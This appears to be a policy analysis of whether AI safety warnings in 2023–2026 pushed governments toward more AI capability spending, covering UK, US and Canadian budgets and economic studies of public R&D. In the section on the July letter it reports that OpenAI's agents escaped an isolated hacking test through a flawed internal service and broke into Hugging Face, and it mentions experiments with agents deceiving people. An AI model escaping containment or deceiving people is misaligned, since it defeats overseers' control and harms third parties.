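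In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had published an essay in April warning against a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce focused on the safety of the most advanced models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed the AI Security Institute.

The budget for the AI Research Resource grew in the same months. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, the government raised it from £100 million to £300 million and promised the taskforce priority access to the resource's computers. Three weeks later the chancellor announced another £500 million for AI computing. The table compares these sums with the other packages.

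| Package | Safety, testing and enforcement | Compute | Compute per unit of safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR task force plan, 2023 | No separate amount | $2.25 billion over six years, including data and training | Unknown |
| US: NAIRR pilot, 2024 | Early priority, no fixed share | $30 million federal, plus donations | Unknown |
| US: Senate roadmap, 2024 | Included, no separate amount | Part of $32 billion a year for AI research | Unknown |
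| Britain: taskforce and research resource, 2023 | £100 million | £300 million | 3 |
| EU: Commission president's speech, 2023 | None stated | Access to existing machines | Not applicable |
| Canada: federal budget, 2024 | C$55.1 million | C$2 billion | 36 |
| California: SB 53, 2025 | Rules, with no sum attached | Planned cluster, with no sum attached | Not applicable |

These are announced amounts, and governments may spend less. The table also understates the importance of regulation, because companies bear most of the cost of complying with SB 53. A strict law with a small enforcement office could do more for safety than a large research grant, so the ratios are useful for comparing budgets but not whole policies.

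### What a shared announcement can show about cause

Safety and compute funding can appear together because they share a cause. ChatGPT made ministers both more interested in AI's capabilities and more worried about its risks, so they would probably have announced something about safety and compute in 2023 and 2024 even if neither budget had influenced the other. Governments also like to combine small items into one large announcement. Canada's press release on its safety institute and supercomputers also covered retraining for workers, and there is no reason to think the retraining led to the supercomputers.

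A better test is whether one part survives when the other is cut. In the United States, the NAIRR survived the end of Biden's safety order, which suggests that it had enough support of its own by 2025. In Britain, the new Labour government shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer and the additional £500 million for AI computing in August 2024, but kept the safety institute. Labour revived the supercomputer the following year as part of its plans for economic growth. Neither budget seems to have depended on the other to survive. Safety arguments could still have helped to get the programmes approved or announced in the first place, after which their users and suppliers had their own reasons to defend them.

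The British taskforce counts against the backfire worry because its money moved from building capability to testing. Ministers had committed £100 million to a project that was largely about national capability. Then, in the months when warnings about extinction were getting the most attention, they appointed Hogarth, who shared those concerns, as its chairman and turned it into a testing institute. The timing and his appointment make it plausible that the warnings contributed to the change. The evidence of influence is better here than for any of the compute budgets, most of which continued earlier plans.

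The strongest reply is that the summit also brought an extra £200 million for the AI Research Resource. If the warnings caused that entire increase, and the taskforce would otherwise have spent all its money on capability, then the warnings moved £100 million from capability to safety and added £200 million to capability. Each gained £100 million overall, so the break-even ratio is 1. The campaign would have done net harm only if a pound spent on capability did more harm than a pound spent on safety did good.

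That calculation is generous to the campaign because the original taskforce already had a safety remit. If half of the taskforce's money would have gone to safety anyway, the warnings added only £50 million to safety and £150 million to capability, making the break-even ratio one third. But attributing all the new computing to the warnings is harsh. The independent review had recommended a large AI computing resource before the summit was planned, and safety researchers received priority access to the machines. If the warnings caused only a quarter of the £200 million increase, they did not raise capability spending overall, even on that assumption about the taskforce.

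Some of the sovereign capability work may only have been delayed. In 2025 Labour created a separate unit for it, which led to the £500 million programme that Liz Kendall promoted in 2026. A two-year delay still helps if the risk comes from building AI too quickly. By then the government was justifying sovereign AI mainly by growth and national resilience, and it had a safety institute that it might not otherwise have created.

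## Case evidence on government responses to the AI safety warnings of 2026

In most of the joint packages, warnings and funding for computing arrived within months of each other, so it is hard to tell whether one led to the other. The order of events was clearer in the United States in 2026. The federal government had committed to leading the world in AI long before the year's most prominent warnings. Several of those warnings came from the heads of the leading AI companies, so officials almost certainly knew about them. If warnings lead governments to spend more on AI capabilities, American spending should have risen faster after the summer of 2026 than earlier plans implied.

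### From the July letter to the Super Intelligence Force

The sequence began in July with an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, the agents reached the open internet through a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold material related to the test. NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents escaped.

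On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He wrote that building AI too fast was "reckless", and offered independent evaluators access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

President Trump first responded the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said the US was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article hostile to him. On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord committing their companies to internal and external reviews of their work. On 4 October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

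Of these responses, the accord is the closest to what Amodei had asked for, since both involve outside scrutiny. It costs the government almost nothing because the companies police themselves. An evaluator who looked only at budgets would miss the accord and any safety benefit it brings, though that benefit is uncertain because the companies can withdraw.

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that he first suggested the term to allay industry leaders' concerns about the risks. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the order as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image.

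Safety writers had used "superintelligence" for decades to name what they feared, but the order made it a brand name for AI in general. Counting how often federal documents mention superintelligence is therefore a misleading way to measure the influence of the warnings. The count will jump after September 2026 because agencies have to use the word, even for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. Counts from company filings may soon be misleading too, since Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory.

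### How Clayton and Trump answered the warnings

Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force, came closest to citing the risk of AI as a reason to develop it faster. Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, had become director of national intelligence in August. On 30 September he told CNBC that super intelligence was "a national security issue", and he rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing the technology. A few days later he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026).

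Clayton and the people who want to slow AI down agree that the technology could threaten national security. But Clayton treats foreign progress as something outside US control, so the US can only choose whether to be ahead or behind. Amodei's plan assumes that coordination among democracies, and eventually with rivals, can change that progress. Clayton could therefore accept everything a campaigner told him about the danger and still want to go faster, unless the campaigner also persuaded him that an agreement was feasible.

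Clayton presented safety as compatible with promoting AI. In the CNBC interview, which Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes at length, he compared AI to aviation, where he said the US had promoted the industry and its safety at the same time. The comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, since Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration both jobs but took away the promotional one in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, because critics thought the two conflicted.

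Trump's own response did not follow Clayton's reasoning. He said in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would never happen. The following day he said that a strong, smart president was the only control AI needed, and complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. The worry about backfire is that officials will believe a warning and draw the wrong conclusion from it, but Trump dismissed the danger and Vance doubted the motives of those describing it.

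A third reply came from David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's first AI "czar" (an informal title for a White House policy coordinator). He told the heads of the AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. In this reply, he called for neither regulation nor public spending. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in his NPR interview that one company's restraint would not relieve the pressure on the rest. He said that Anthropic had slowed down several times before, but he did not say when or what it had slowed.

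Clayton and Trump supported the same policy even though only Clayton took the danger seriously, which suggests that the policy did not depend much on what either man thought of the warnings. Trump may have accepted the warnings' claims about AI's power, since he wrote that many people consider superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But AI companies make much the same claims, and he had been hearing them from the companies for longer.

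### The Force's mandate and money

AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces in full Trump's announcement, which gives the Force the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. Under its charter, members have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authorities. They must also avoid overregulation. Counting from 4 October, their report is due around 1 February 2027.

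Those named as leading the Force with Clayton are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Reuters lists Vance, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the White House chief of staff as members, with Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the outside advisers. None of the people named comes from the government's AI testing centre. The members can still ask its staff for advice, but unlike the defence department, the centre has no permanent representative in the group.

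The administration had apparently not disclosed a budget for the Force by early December. Trump's announcement mentions no money, and the charter's reference to existing authorities suggests that agencies were meant to use powers they already had. Financial Express describes the Force as a body that coordinates policy, not a research laboratory.

In September Trump said that he would model an AI force on the Space Force, a branch of the military that spends tens of billions of dollars a year. In October he instead created a committee to write a report. The committee's name could mislead somebody compiling a list of capability programmes, but it would be wrong to record it as a public budget for AI capabilities. Its recommendations could later produce such a budget. They could also produce a public budget for AI safety, for instance if the members ask for a properly staffed office to investigate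 AI incidents.

The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum dated 13 October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions for the misuse of AI, act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecuting criminals who use AI is a safety function, but the task force also takes over the work of one that the department had announced in January to challenge state AI laws in court. If those lawsuits succeed, Americans could lose safety rules without Congress spending more on AI capabilities. Because the department announced the earlier task force in January, the summer's warnings cannot have started the campaign against state laws.

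### Local limits, Congress and the election

Other American politicians have tried to restrain AI. The most concrete limits are on data centres and began before the 2026 warnings. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. The same month, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project after residents objected to its expected water and electricity use. In February 2026 New York legislators introduced a bill to stop permits for new data centres for at least three years. Concerns about utility bills, water and land drove these decisions and proposals far more than fear of losing control of AI.

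Senator Bernie Sanders is an exception, because he was targeting AI itself when he called for a national moratorium on data-centre construction in December 2025. He said a halt would give democracy time to catch up. Even his call came seven months before the July letter. Safety advocates in 2026 therefore can't take credit for the local limits, for the same reason that critics can't blame them for a race policy that dates from 2025.

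Local limits also don't directly reduce public budgets for AI capabilities, because most of the projects are private. A moratorium in one county may only send the developer to the next, so the limits slow AI only if they make sites scarce across the country. Trump encouraged such moves in early November, when he posted that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence," that he would work with states that wanted to become rich from it, and that it was foolish to turn such riches down, according to *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

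The warnings more plausibly influenced Congress. Reuters reports that several lawmakers from both parties responded with alarm and called for more action. On 15 September Sanders appeared in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, at an event urging Congress to move faster on safeguards. In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her response is the clearest case in 2026 of a warning having its intended effect, because she cited the engineers' warnings as her reason. But she is one of 435 representatives, and her party was still in the minority when she wrote.

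Wang's post supported caution, but he ran Scale AI when it bought its newspaper advertisement in favor of a race to win an AI war, and he was selling AI on both occasions.

Supporters of pacing have also proposed ways to make a slowdown possible. Clark told NPR that the companies could not yet have their claims about their own systems validated by anyone outside. Evaluators with employee-level access would help fill this gap, as would tools for checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Government funding for this work would count as safety spending. So far, companies have promised access but could later restrict it, and Congress has not funded a public body to do the work.

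The 3 November elections may have strengthened the case for restraint. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that by mid-November Democrats had gained more than 40 House seats and at least eight Senate seats, enough to control both chambers from January. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that voters had made clear in the election that they viewed AI unfavourably. But the country was also at war with Iran, and voters had many other reasons to choose a party, so the swing can't be read as a vote on AI.

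The new majority may not want smaller AI budgets either. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee, has called for more money for Democratic priorities, which could include university research and public computing. Senators from both parties already support these through the CREATE AI Act. A Congress that regulates AI companies more strictly could also spend more on AI capabilities.

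### Incidents, lobbying and earlier policy

The main obstacle to attributing any of these responses to advocacy is that the Hugging Face attack helped cause both the warnings and the reactions to them. Amodei cited the attack in his essay. Clark told NPR that when earlier experiments showed agents deceiving people or escaping, "it was all academic", whereas in 2026 it had happened in the real world. Officials would have learned of a mass break-in by AI agents without any advocacy, and an intelligence chief would probably still have called it a national security issue.

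The charter of the Super Intelligence Force supports this explanation. Under it, the Force must review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, which fits the July attack much more closely than a call to slow development. A campaign that wants credit for that review should estimate how likely the review would have been after the attack without the campaign. Critics should apply the same test before blaming the campaign for any spending the Force later recommends.

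Commercial interests also complicate the attribution. Clark asked for common safety standards and outside scrutiny, but also said that the US should keep its lead over China, partly by restricting exports of powerful chips. His position is closer to Clayton's than to a campaigner's call for a halt. It also suits Anthropic, because its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. Among AI's promoters, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, advises Trump on AI, according to AFP, and Nvidia profits when anyone builds more computing power. So if the administration spends more to stay ahead, companies that warn about AI and companies that promote it will both have asked for that spending.

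For a funder, the effects of grant-funded safety advocacy are distinct from the effects of statements by AI company heads. A grant to a non-profit that campaigns for a pause did not pay for Amodei's essay, and Anthropic would have had reasons to comment on national policy anyway. The grant is partly responsible for the government response only if the non-profit's work changed what the company heads said or how officials received it. Amodei and Clark also did not ask for a national AI programme. To keep the lead, they proposed export controls, which cost little public money at home.

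Existing policy explains most of what the administration said about leadership. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 measures, which Sacks justified by saying that the US had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. That November, Trump's order creating the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission described a race for global technological dominance. His October 2026 announcement that America should continue to lead used milder language than either of these earlier statements.

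Most of what the administration added after September concerned risk: external reviews, an inquiry into incident reporting and a group to coordinate prosecutions. Its new statements about leadership mostly repeated old ones. If the warnings had made it keener to race, its language should have become more urgent. This is evidence against a large backfire effect, though language is a poor measure of spending. The voluntary accord may also have helped the administration argue that binding rules were unnecessary.

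### What Congress had appropriated by early December

Federal funding changed much less than federal language. On 1 September, before Amodei's essay, Congress passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government open when the annual spending bills are late. Trump signed it the next day. It runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*) and keeps funding largely at the previous year's levels, according to the law firm Akin's analysis, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

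By 30 November none of the twelve regular spending bills for the 2027 fiscal year had become law. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that the House had passed three and the Senate none. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, released drafts of all twelve bills in November, and the committee published the last five on 16 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The drafts are proposals from a party that is about to lose its majority, and Collins lost her seat.

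| Federal action in 2026 | What it does | Money for AI by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing resolution, 2 September | Keeps the government open to 11 December | Largely 2026 levels |
| White House accord, 29 September | Commits companies to reviews | None disclosed |
| Order on "super intelligence", 29 September | Changes official wording | None disclosed |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Coordinates policy and reports on AI | None disclosed |
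| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Coordinates AI prosecutions and legal advice | None disclosed |
| Senate drafts, 10 to 16 November | Propose full-year spending | Not law |

The administration's next request to Congress also gives little sign of an emergency AI programme. In late November the White House budget office asked for exceptions to flat funding in another temporary law, lasting to 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes items including $2 billion more for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and more than $20 billion for submarines. None is an AI programme, although Akin's list is incomplete and missile defence may well use AI. If the administration had come to fear losing an AI race that winter, this request would have been an obvious chance to ask for money.

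So far, Congress has appropriated no new capability spending that can be attributed to the 2026 warnings. This is weaker evidence against the backfire worry than it sounds. Temporary funding laws generally forbid agencies to start new programmes, so Congress had already blocked the usual way for warnings to lead to new spending before Amodei published his essay. The same restriction applied to safety programmes, and the warnings had not led to any newly appropriated safety spending either. Agencies can also move some existing funds towards AI, and part of the intelligence budget is secret, so actual spending may have shifted a little without appearing in the published bills.

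The Senate's draft defence bill totals $1.072 trillion. Its regular defence budget includes $69 billion that would otherwise have come through reconciliation, a separate legislative procedure. Comparing only the regular defence budgets before and after the warnings would therefore show a $69 billion increase that had nothing to do with AI and was mostly a change in accounting.

A fairer comparison will soon be possible between the House and Senate versions of the twelve bills. The House committee had passed its versions by September, so its members must have written most of the text before Amodei's essay, whereas the Senate drafts came out two months after it. An analyst could list every item for AI computing, military AI and AI testing in both sets, then check whether the Senate's funding exceeds the House's by more than it usually did in previous years, since the Senate might prefer higher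 AI spending for its own reasons.

Clayton's report could also affect the budget late in the process. If Congress extends temporary funding to the end of March, the report will arrive about two months before the deadline, while a new Democratic majority is still negotiating the final bills with a Republican president. A recommendation to fund either national AI computing or incident investigation could then reach the budget within weeks.

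## Economic evidence on how far public money speeds up AI

When a warning persuades a government to spend more on AI, the extra money speeds up AI only if it buys something that companies would not have built themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. No AI programme that Congress has funded, including the Genesis Mission, comes close to that amount.

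### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has run since November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank in Washington, describes two parts. One is a shared platform of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. The other is a list of 26 problems to solve with AI, such as delivering fusion energy sooner, predicting water supplies, cleaning up nuclear sites and maintaining the nuclear arsenal.

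Many of these problems need specially built models because general chatbots can't solve them. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor does little to bring superintelligence closer. But other parts of Genesis are more general. One of the 26 problems is how to build better data centres faster, and the new supercomputers could train many kinds of model.

The main advocates for the Genesis Mission work in the Department of Energy, which runs it. Its director, Darío Gil, is the department's under secretary for science. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026) reports that Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April 2026 that "we need a lot more" money but could not say how much. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) argues that America must lead in AI to ensure its economic strength, technological leadership and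 national security. President Biden's administration had proposed a similar effort to apply AI to science, but it never got beyond planning. Demand from the national laboratories and a general wish to lead are enough to explain Genesis without any warning about catastrophe.

The programme has received little new money. The 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and another $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department also announced $320 million of awards for the platform and a competition worth about $294 million for research teams. IFP notes that most of the money for these two rounds came from the department's regular budget, so adding all four figures would count some dollars twice.

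The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If they shared the whole $294 million, the average project would receive about $1 million. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes a July selection that drew on applications from all 50 states. Spreading money this widely helps win votes in Congress, but it's a poor way to build one very powerful system.

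FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports larger commitments to Genesis, with more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies in computing, access to models and other support. Neither total measures new spending. The department took most of the 26 problems from research its laboratories were already doing, so some of the agencies' money might have gone to the same work without Genesis. The companies' contributions are partly in kind, and computing that a company prices at $100 may cost it much less to provide.

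Some of the money may also have come from other research, though Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the department moved money from biology to AI, capability spending rose without an increase in the total science budget, but if it only renamed existing AI projects, capability spending stayed the same.

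### What Congress did with the $1.2 billion request

For the 2027 fiscal year, the department asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would lead Genesis and pay for AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. According to a footnote in the request, the money would come from unspent funds provided by the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) instead describes the $1.2 billion as reallocated from the department's Office of Science.

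The two accounts are compatible because the administration could fund the new office with old infrastructure money while cutting the Office of Science by almost the same amount. It proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, and total funding for the offices under Gil would have risen by only $116 million. Biological and environmental research would have lost 54% of its budget and basic energy sciences 20%, but advanced computing only 1%. The request would therefore have added far more than $116 million to the public capability budget.

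The House bill gave the new office no money but raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in 2026. House appropriators supported Genesis itself but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft, released on 12 November, also rejected the office. It recommended at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three existing offices, or 39% of the request.

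The senators preferred to spend the money on other things rather than simply save it. Their draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*, slightly more than the $53.9 billion the administration had requested.

The final amount for 2027 was still undecided in early December. The department and its laboratories were running on temporary funding, and Gil was lobbying Congress for more. Neither chamber's version includes the $1.2 billion office, so an evaluator should not count that money as spending.

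The timing is also relevant to the backfire worry. The administration made its request in April and the House committee rejected it in May, before the July open letter and the attack on Hugging Face. The Senate committee could have restored the money in November, after two months of prominent warnings, but didn't. In this one case, members of Congress had heard that AI was dangerous and could have funded an existing proposal for a capability programme, but they declined to pay for it in full. They may have been thinking mainly about the national laboratories in their own states.

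### The Pentagon's much larger request

The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production in its 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The infrastructure request alone is about 38 times the request for the Energy Department's AI office.

The $46 billion is capability spending under almost any definition. The drone money is harder to classify, because much of it would pay for airframes, motors and explosives. Buying 10,000 more drones with existing software would expand the use of AI in war without improving the underlying models. Someone mainly concerned about loss of control over advanced AI should count only the part that pays for better autonomy, but someone worried about automated weapons may want to count all of it.

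The administration asked for both sums through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. It argued that reconciliation was well suited to large, one-time investments. House appropriators called its plan to fund defence this way "risky and uncoordinated". Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations panel, said that deterring America's adversaries was "bigger than one-time surges of cash", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

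The Senate's regular defence bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which $3 billion would go to a Pentagon working group on autonomous systems. MeriTalk reports that the bill uses regular funds for autonomous systems, missile defence and munitions, but does not mention any for the $46 billion of AI infrastructure. Defense Daily reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's panel, has said Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the request is unlikely to pass in its original form.

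A campaign that made a $46 billion programme one percentage point more likely would add $460 million to expected capability spending, about as much as the Senate's draft recommends for Genesis.

### The ratio of public to private money

The $1.2 billion that the Energy Department wanted is about 0.17% of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to invest in 2026, or less than 15 hours of their planned spending.

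A percentage says little about time, which is what matters if advocacy might bring dangerous AI forward. A rough conversion is possible if AI progress depends on total spending. The companies' planned investment rose by 77% between 2025 and 2026, from about $410 billion. If public money adds a share *s* to private spending that grows by a fraction *g* each year, the total reaches any given level earlier by:

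ln(1 + *s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the $1.2 billion request, *s* is 0.0017 and *g* is 0.77, which gives 0.003 years, or about one day.

| Public money | Status | Share of $725 billion | Time by which it brings spending forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, $30 million | Spent or committed | 0.004% | 40 minutes |
| Genesis funds in the 2025 budget law, $265 million | Law | 0.04% | 6 hours |
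| Senate draft for Genesis, $467.8 million | Not law | 0.06% | 10 hours |
| Energy Department AI and quantum office, $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers | 0.17% | 1 day |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, $46 billion | Requested | 6.3% | 39 days |
| National project on the scale of Apollo, $244 billion a year | Hypothetical | 34% | 6 months |

These times assume that every public dollar adds to private spending rather than replacing it, and is as useful for AI progress as a private dollar. They also depend on how fast private spending grows. If that growth slowed to 20% a year, the Energy Department's office would bring spending forward by about three days and the Pentagon's infrastructure by about four months. Public money therefore matters more in a slump, when companies are cutting back and a government might be tempted to rescue them.

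### Why the ratio can mislead

The ratio can make public money look less important than it is. Companies spend most of their money on products they expect to sell within a few years. Governments pay for basic research that no single company could profit from, and some of that research later becomes essential. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, began at a government laboratory, and DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

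A government can also remove obstacles that companies can't easily pay to remove. A data centre needs land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and a year's delay in any of them can hold up billions of dollars of chips. In the same budget as the AI office, the Energy Department asked for $3.5 billion to increase the supply of reliable electricity, and cited AI and data centres among the reasons for growing demand. That request is almost three times the size of the one for the AI office, but a search limited to programmes labelled "AI" would miss it.

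Guaranteed demand works in a similar way. If the Pentagon promises to buy computing for ten years, a company can borrow against that contract and build more than the government pays for in the first year. Some public contributions never appear in a budget. Members of the Genesis consortium, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, are supposed to get access to the Energy Department's data, expertise and infrastructure in return for their help. If scientific data from national laboratories makes a company's general models better, AI capability rises without an appropriation.

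The ratio can also exaggerate the effect of public money. If chip factories are running at full capacity, a government that buys 10,000 advanced chips may only take them from a company that would have used them. A national laboratory may build a model much like one a company already sells. IFP points out that industry leads in developing AI models for science and spends far more on computing than the government can. It suggests that the Energy Department consider whether to coordinate and reduce risk for others rather than try to lead on its own.

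The $725 billion isn't a perfect comparison either. It leaves out other AI companies and foreign governments, and it includes some investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Neither error changes the conclusion that the Genesis budget is tiny next to private investment.

### Studies of whether public research money attracts private money

Economists have measured how private research spending responds to public money, though not in AI. The effect is hard to isolate because governments often support industries that already look promising. If public and private spending both rise in those industries, the public money may not have caused any of the private increase.

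In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen dealt with this by studying defence research. Governments usually change defence budgets because of wars and foreign policy, and seldom because one industry has better commercial prospects than another. The researchers predicted changes in each industry's public funding from national changes in defence research spending and the industry's usual share of that spending. They then tested whether private research followed the predicted changes, using data on industries in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) and on individual French firms.

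"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by about 5% to 6%. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. If that held for AI, American defence money could also speed up foreign laboratories, including those of rivals, even if no foreign government reacted.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spent more on research, the salaries of scientists and engineers rose because the supply of trained people could not grow quickly. Some of the money therefore went to higher salaries rather than more research. Companies without government contracts had to pay the higher salaries too. Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of the effects of research policy could be 30% to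 50% too high. Moretti and colleagues looked for this effect and found that the number of people doing research also rose, so higher pay did not fully explain their result.

The best evidence on the Energy Department itself comes from its grants to small firms. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies that officials had ranked just high enough to win a grant with companies that had just missed. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Larger grants at the next stage had much less effect. Public money seems to help most when it lets a small firm test an idea that investors would not yet fund.

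### Returns to government research

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) asked more broadly whether public research makes the whole American economy more productive. They studied major postwar changes in research appropriations for five agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used historical records to separate changes that responded to the state of the economy from changes that Congress made for other reasons, such as alarm at the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik.

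Increases in public non-defence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity. The first version of the paper estimated the return at 150% to 300%, and a later version estimated it at 140% to 210%. Roughly, this means an extra dollar of accumulated public research adds more than a dollar to business output each year. By the later estimate, government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

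The gains took most of a decade or longer to appear, and Fieldhouse and Mertens did not find comparable gains from defence research. That result is hard to reconcile with the crowd-in that Moretti and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that defence money leads companies to do more research, but much of it is useful only to the military. Another is that defence budgets also pay for testing and engineering on specific weapons, which has little use elsewhere. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't apply the high return on civilian science to the Pentagon's AI request.

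### Whether these estimates apply to AI in 2026

The crowd-in estimate is a ratio of percentages, so it cannot be applied to AI without adjustment. Suppose, for illustration, that the government already spent $5 billion a year on AI capability. A 10% increase would cost $500 million. If private spending rose by 5% in response, the four companies would invest another $36 billion, or an implausible $72 for every public dollar. In an industry where companies spend only twice as much as the government, the same percentages imply a much more believable $1 of private money per public dollar.

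The lower figure would hold in AI only if the public money went to firms that lack funds, or to work that makes firms' own research more profitable. The companies that spend $725 billion a year don't need a $1 million grant to start a project, but a new drone company or a university spin-off might. The Pentagon's drone programme is therefore more likely to crowd in private spending than the supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

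Supply would also have to grow with demand. Moretti and colleagues studied industries that could usually hire more researchers or buy more equipment within a few years. If AI companies are competing for the same engineers, advanced chips and electricity, public purchases may raise prices and crowd out some private work. With complete crowd-out, each public dollar replaces a private dollar and total capability spending doesn't change. For AI, a range from complete crowd-out to about one extra private dollar per public dollar is easier to defend than any single estimate.

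The studies' findings also may not apply to the proposed spending, because they measured research, while most of the $1.2 billion request and perhaps all of the Pentagon's $46 billion would buy infrastructure. Computers have an effect as soon as they are running, so the long delay that Fieldhouse and Mertens found would not apply to them, though it probably would apply to research on new mathematics or materials for better chips. Public spending on compute is therefore more worrying for somebody who expects dangerous AI within five years, while spending on basic research matters more to somebody who expects it in 20 years.

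Productivity is also different from AI capability. A better drug or a cheaper reactor counts as a productivity gain in Fieldhouse and Mertens's study, and most people worried about AI would welcome both. A high return on government research is therefore not evidence that the research makes AI more dangerous. It may mean that cutting biology research to pay for AI supercomputers would leave the economy worse off.

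### How large a national project could be

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how large a national AI project could be, starting from two historical programmes. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP a year and the Apollo programme about 0.8%. The same shares would now be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

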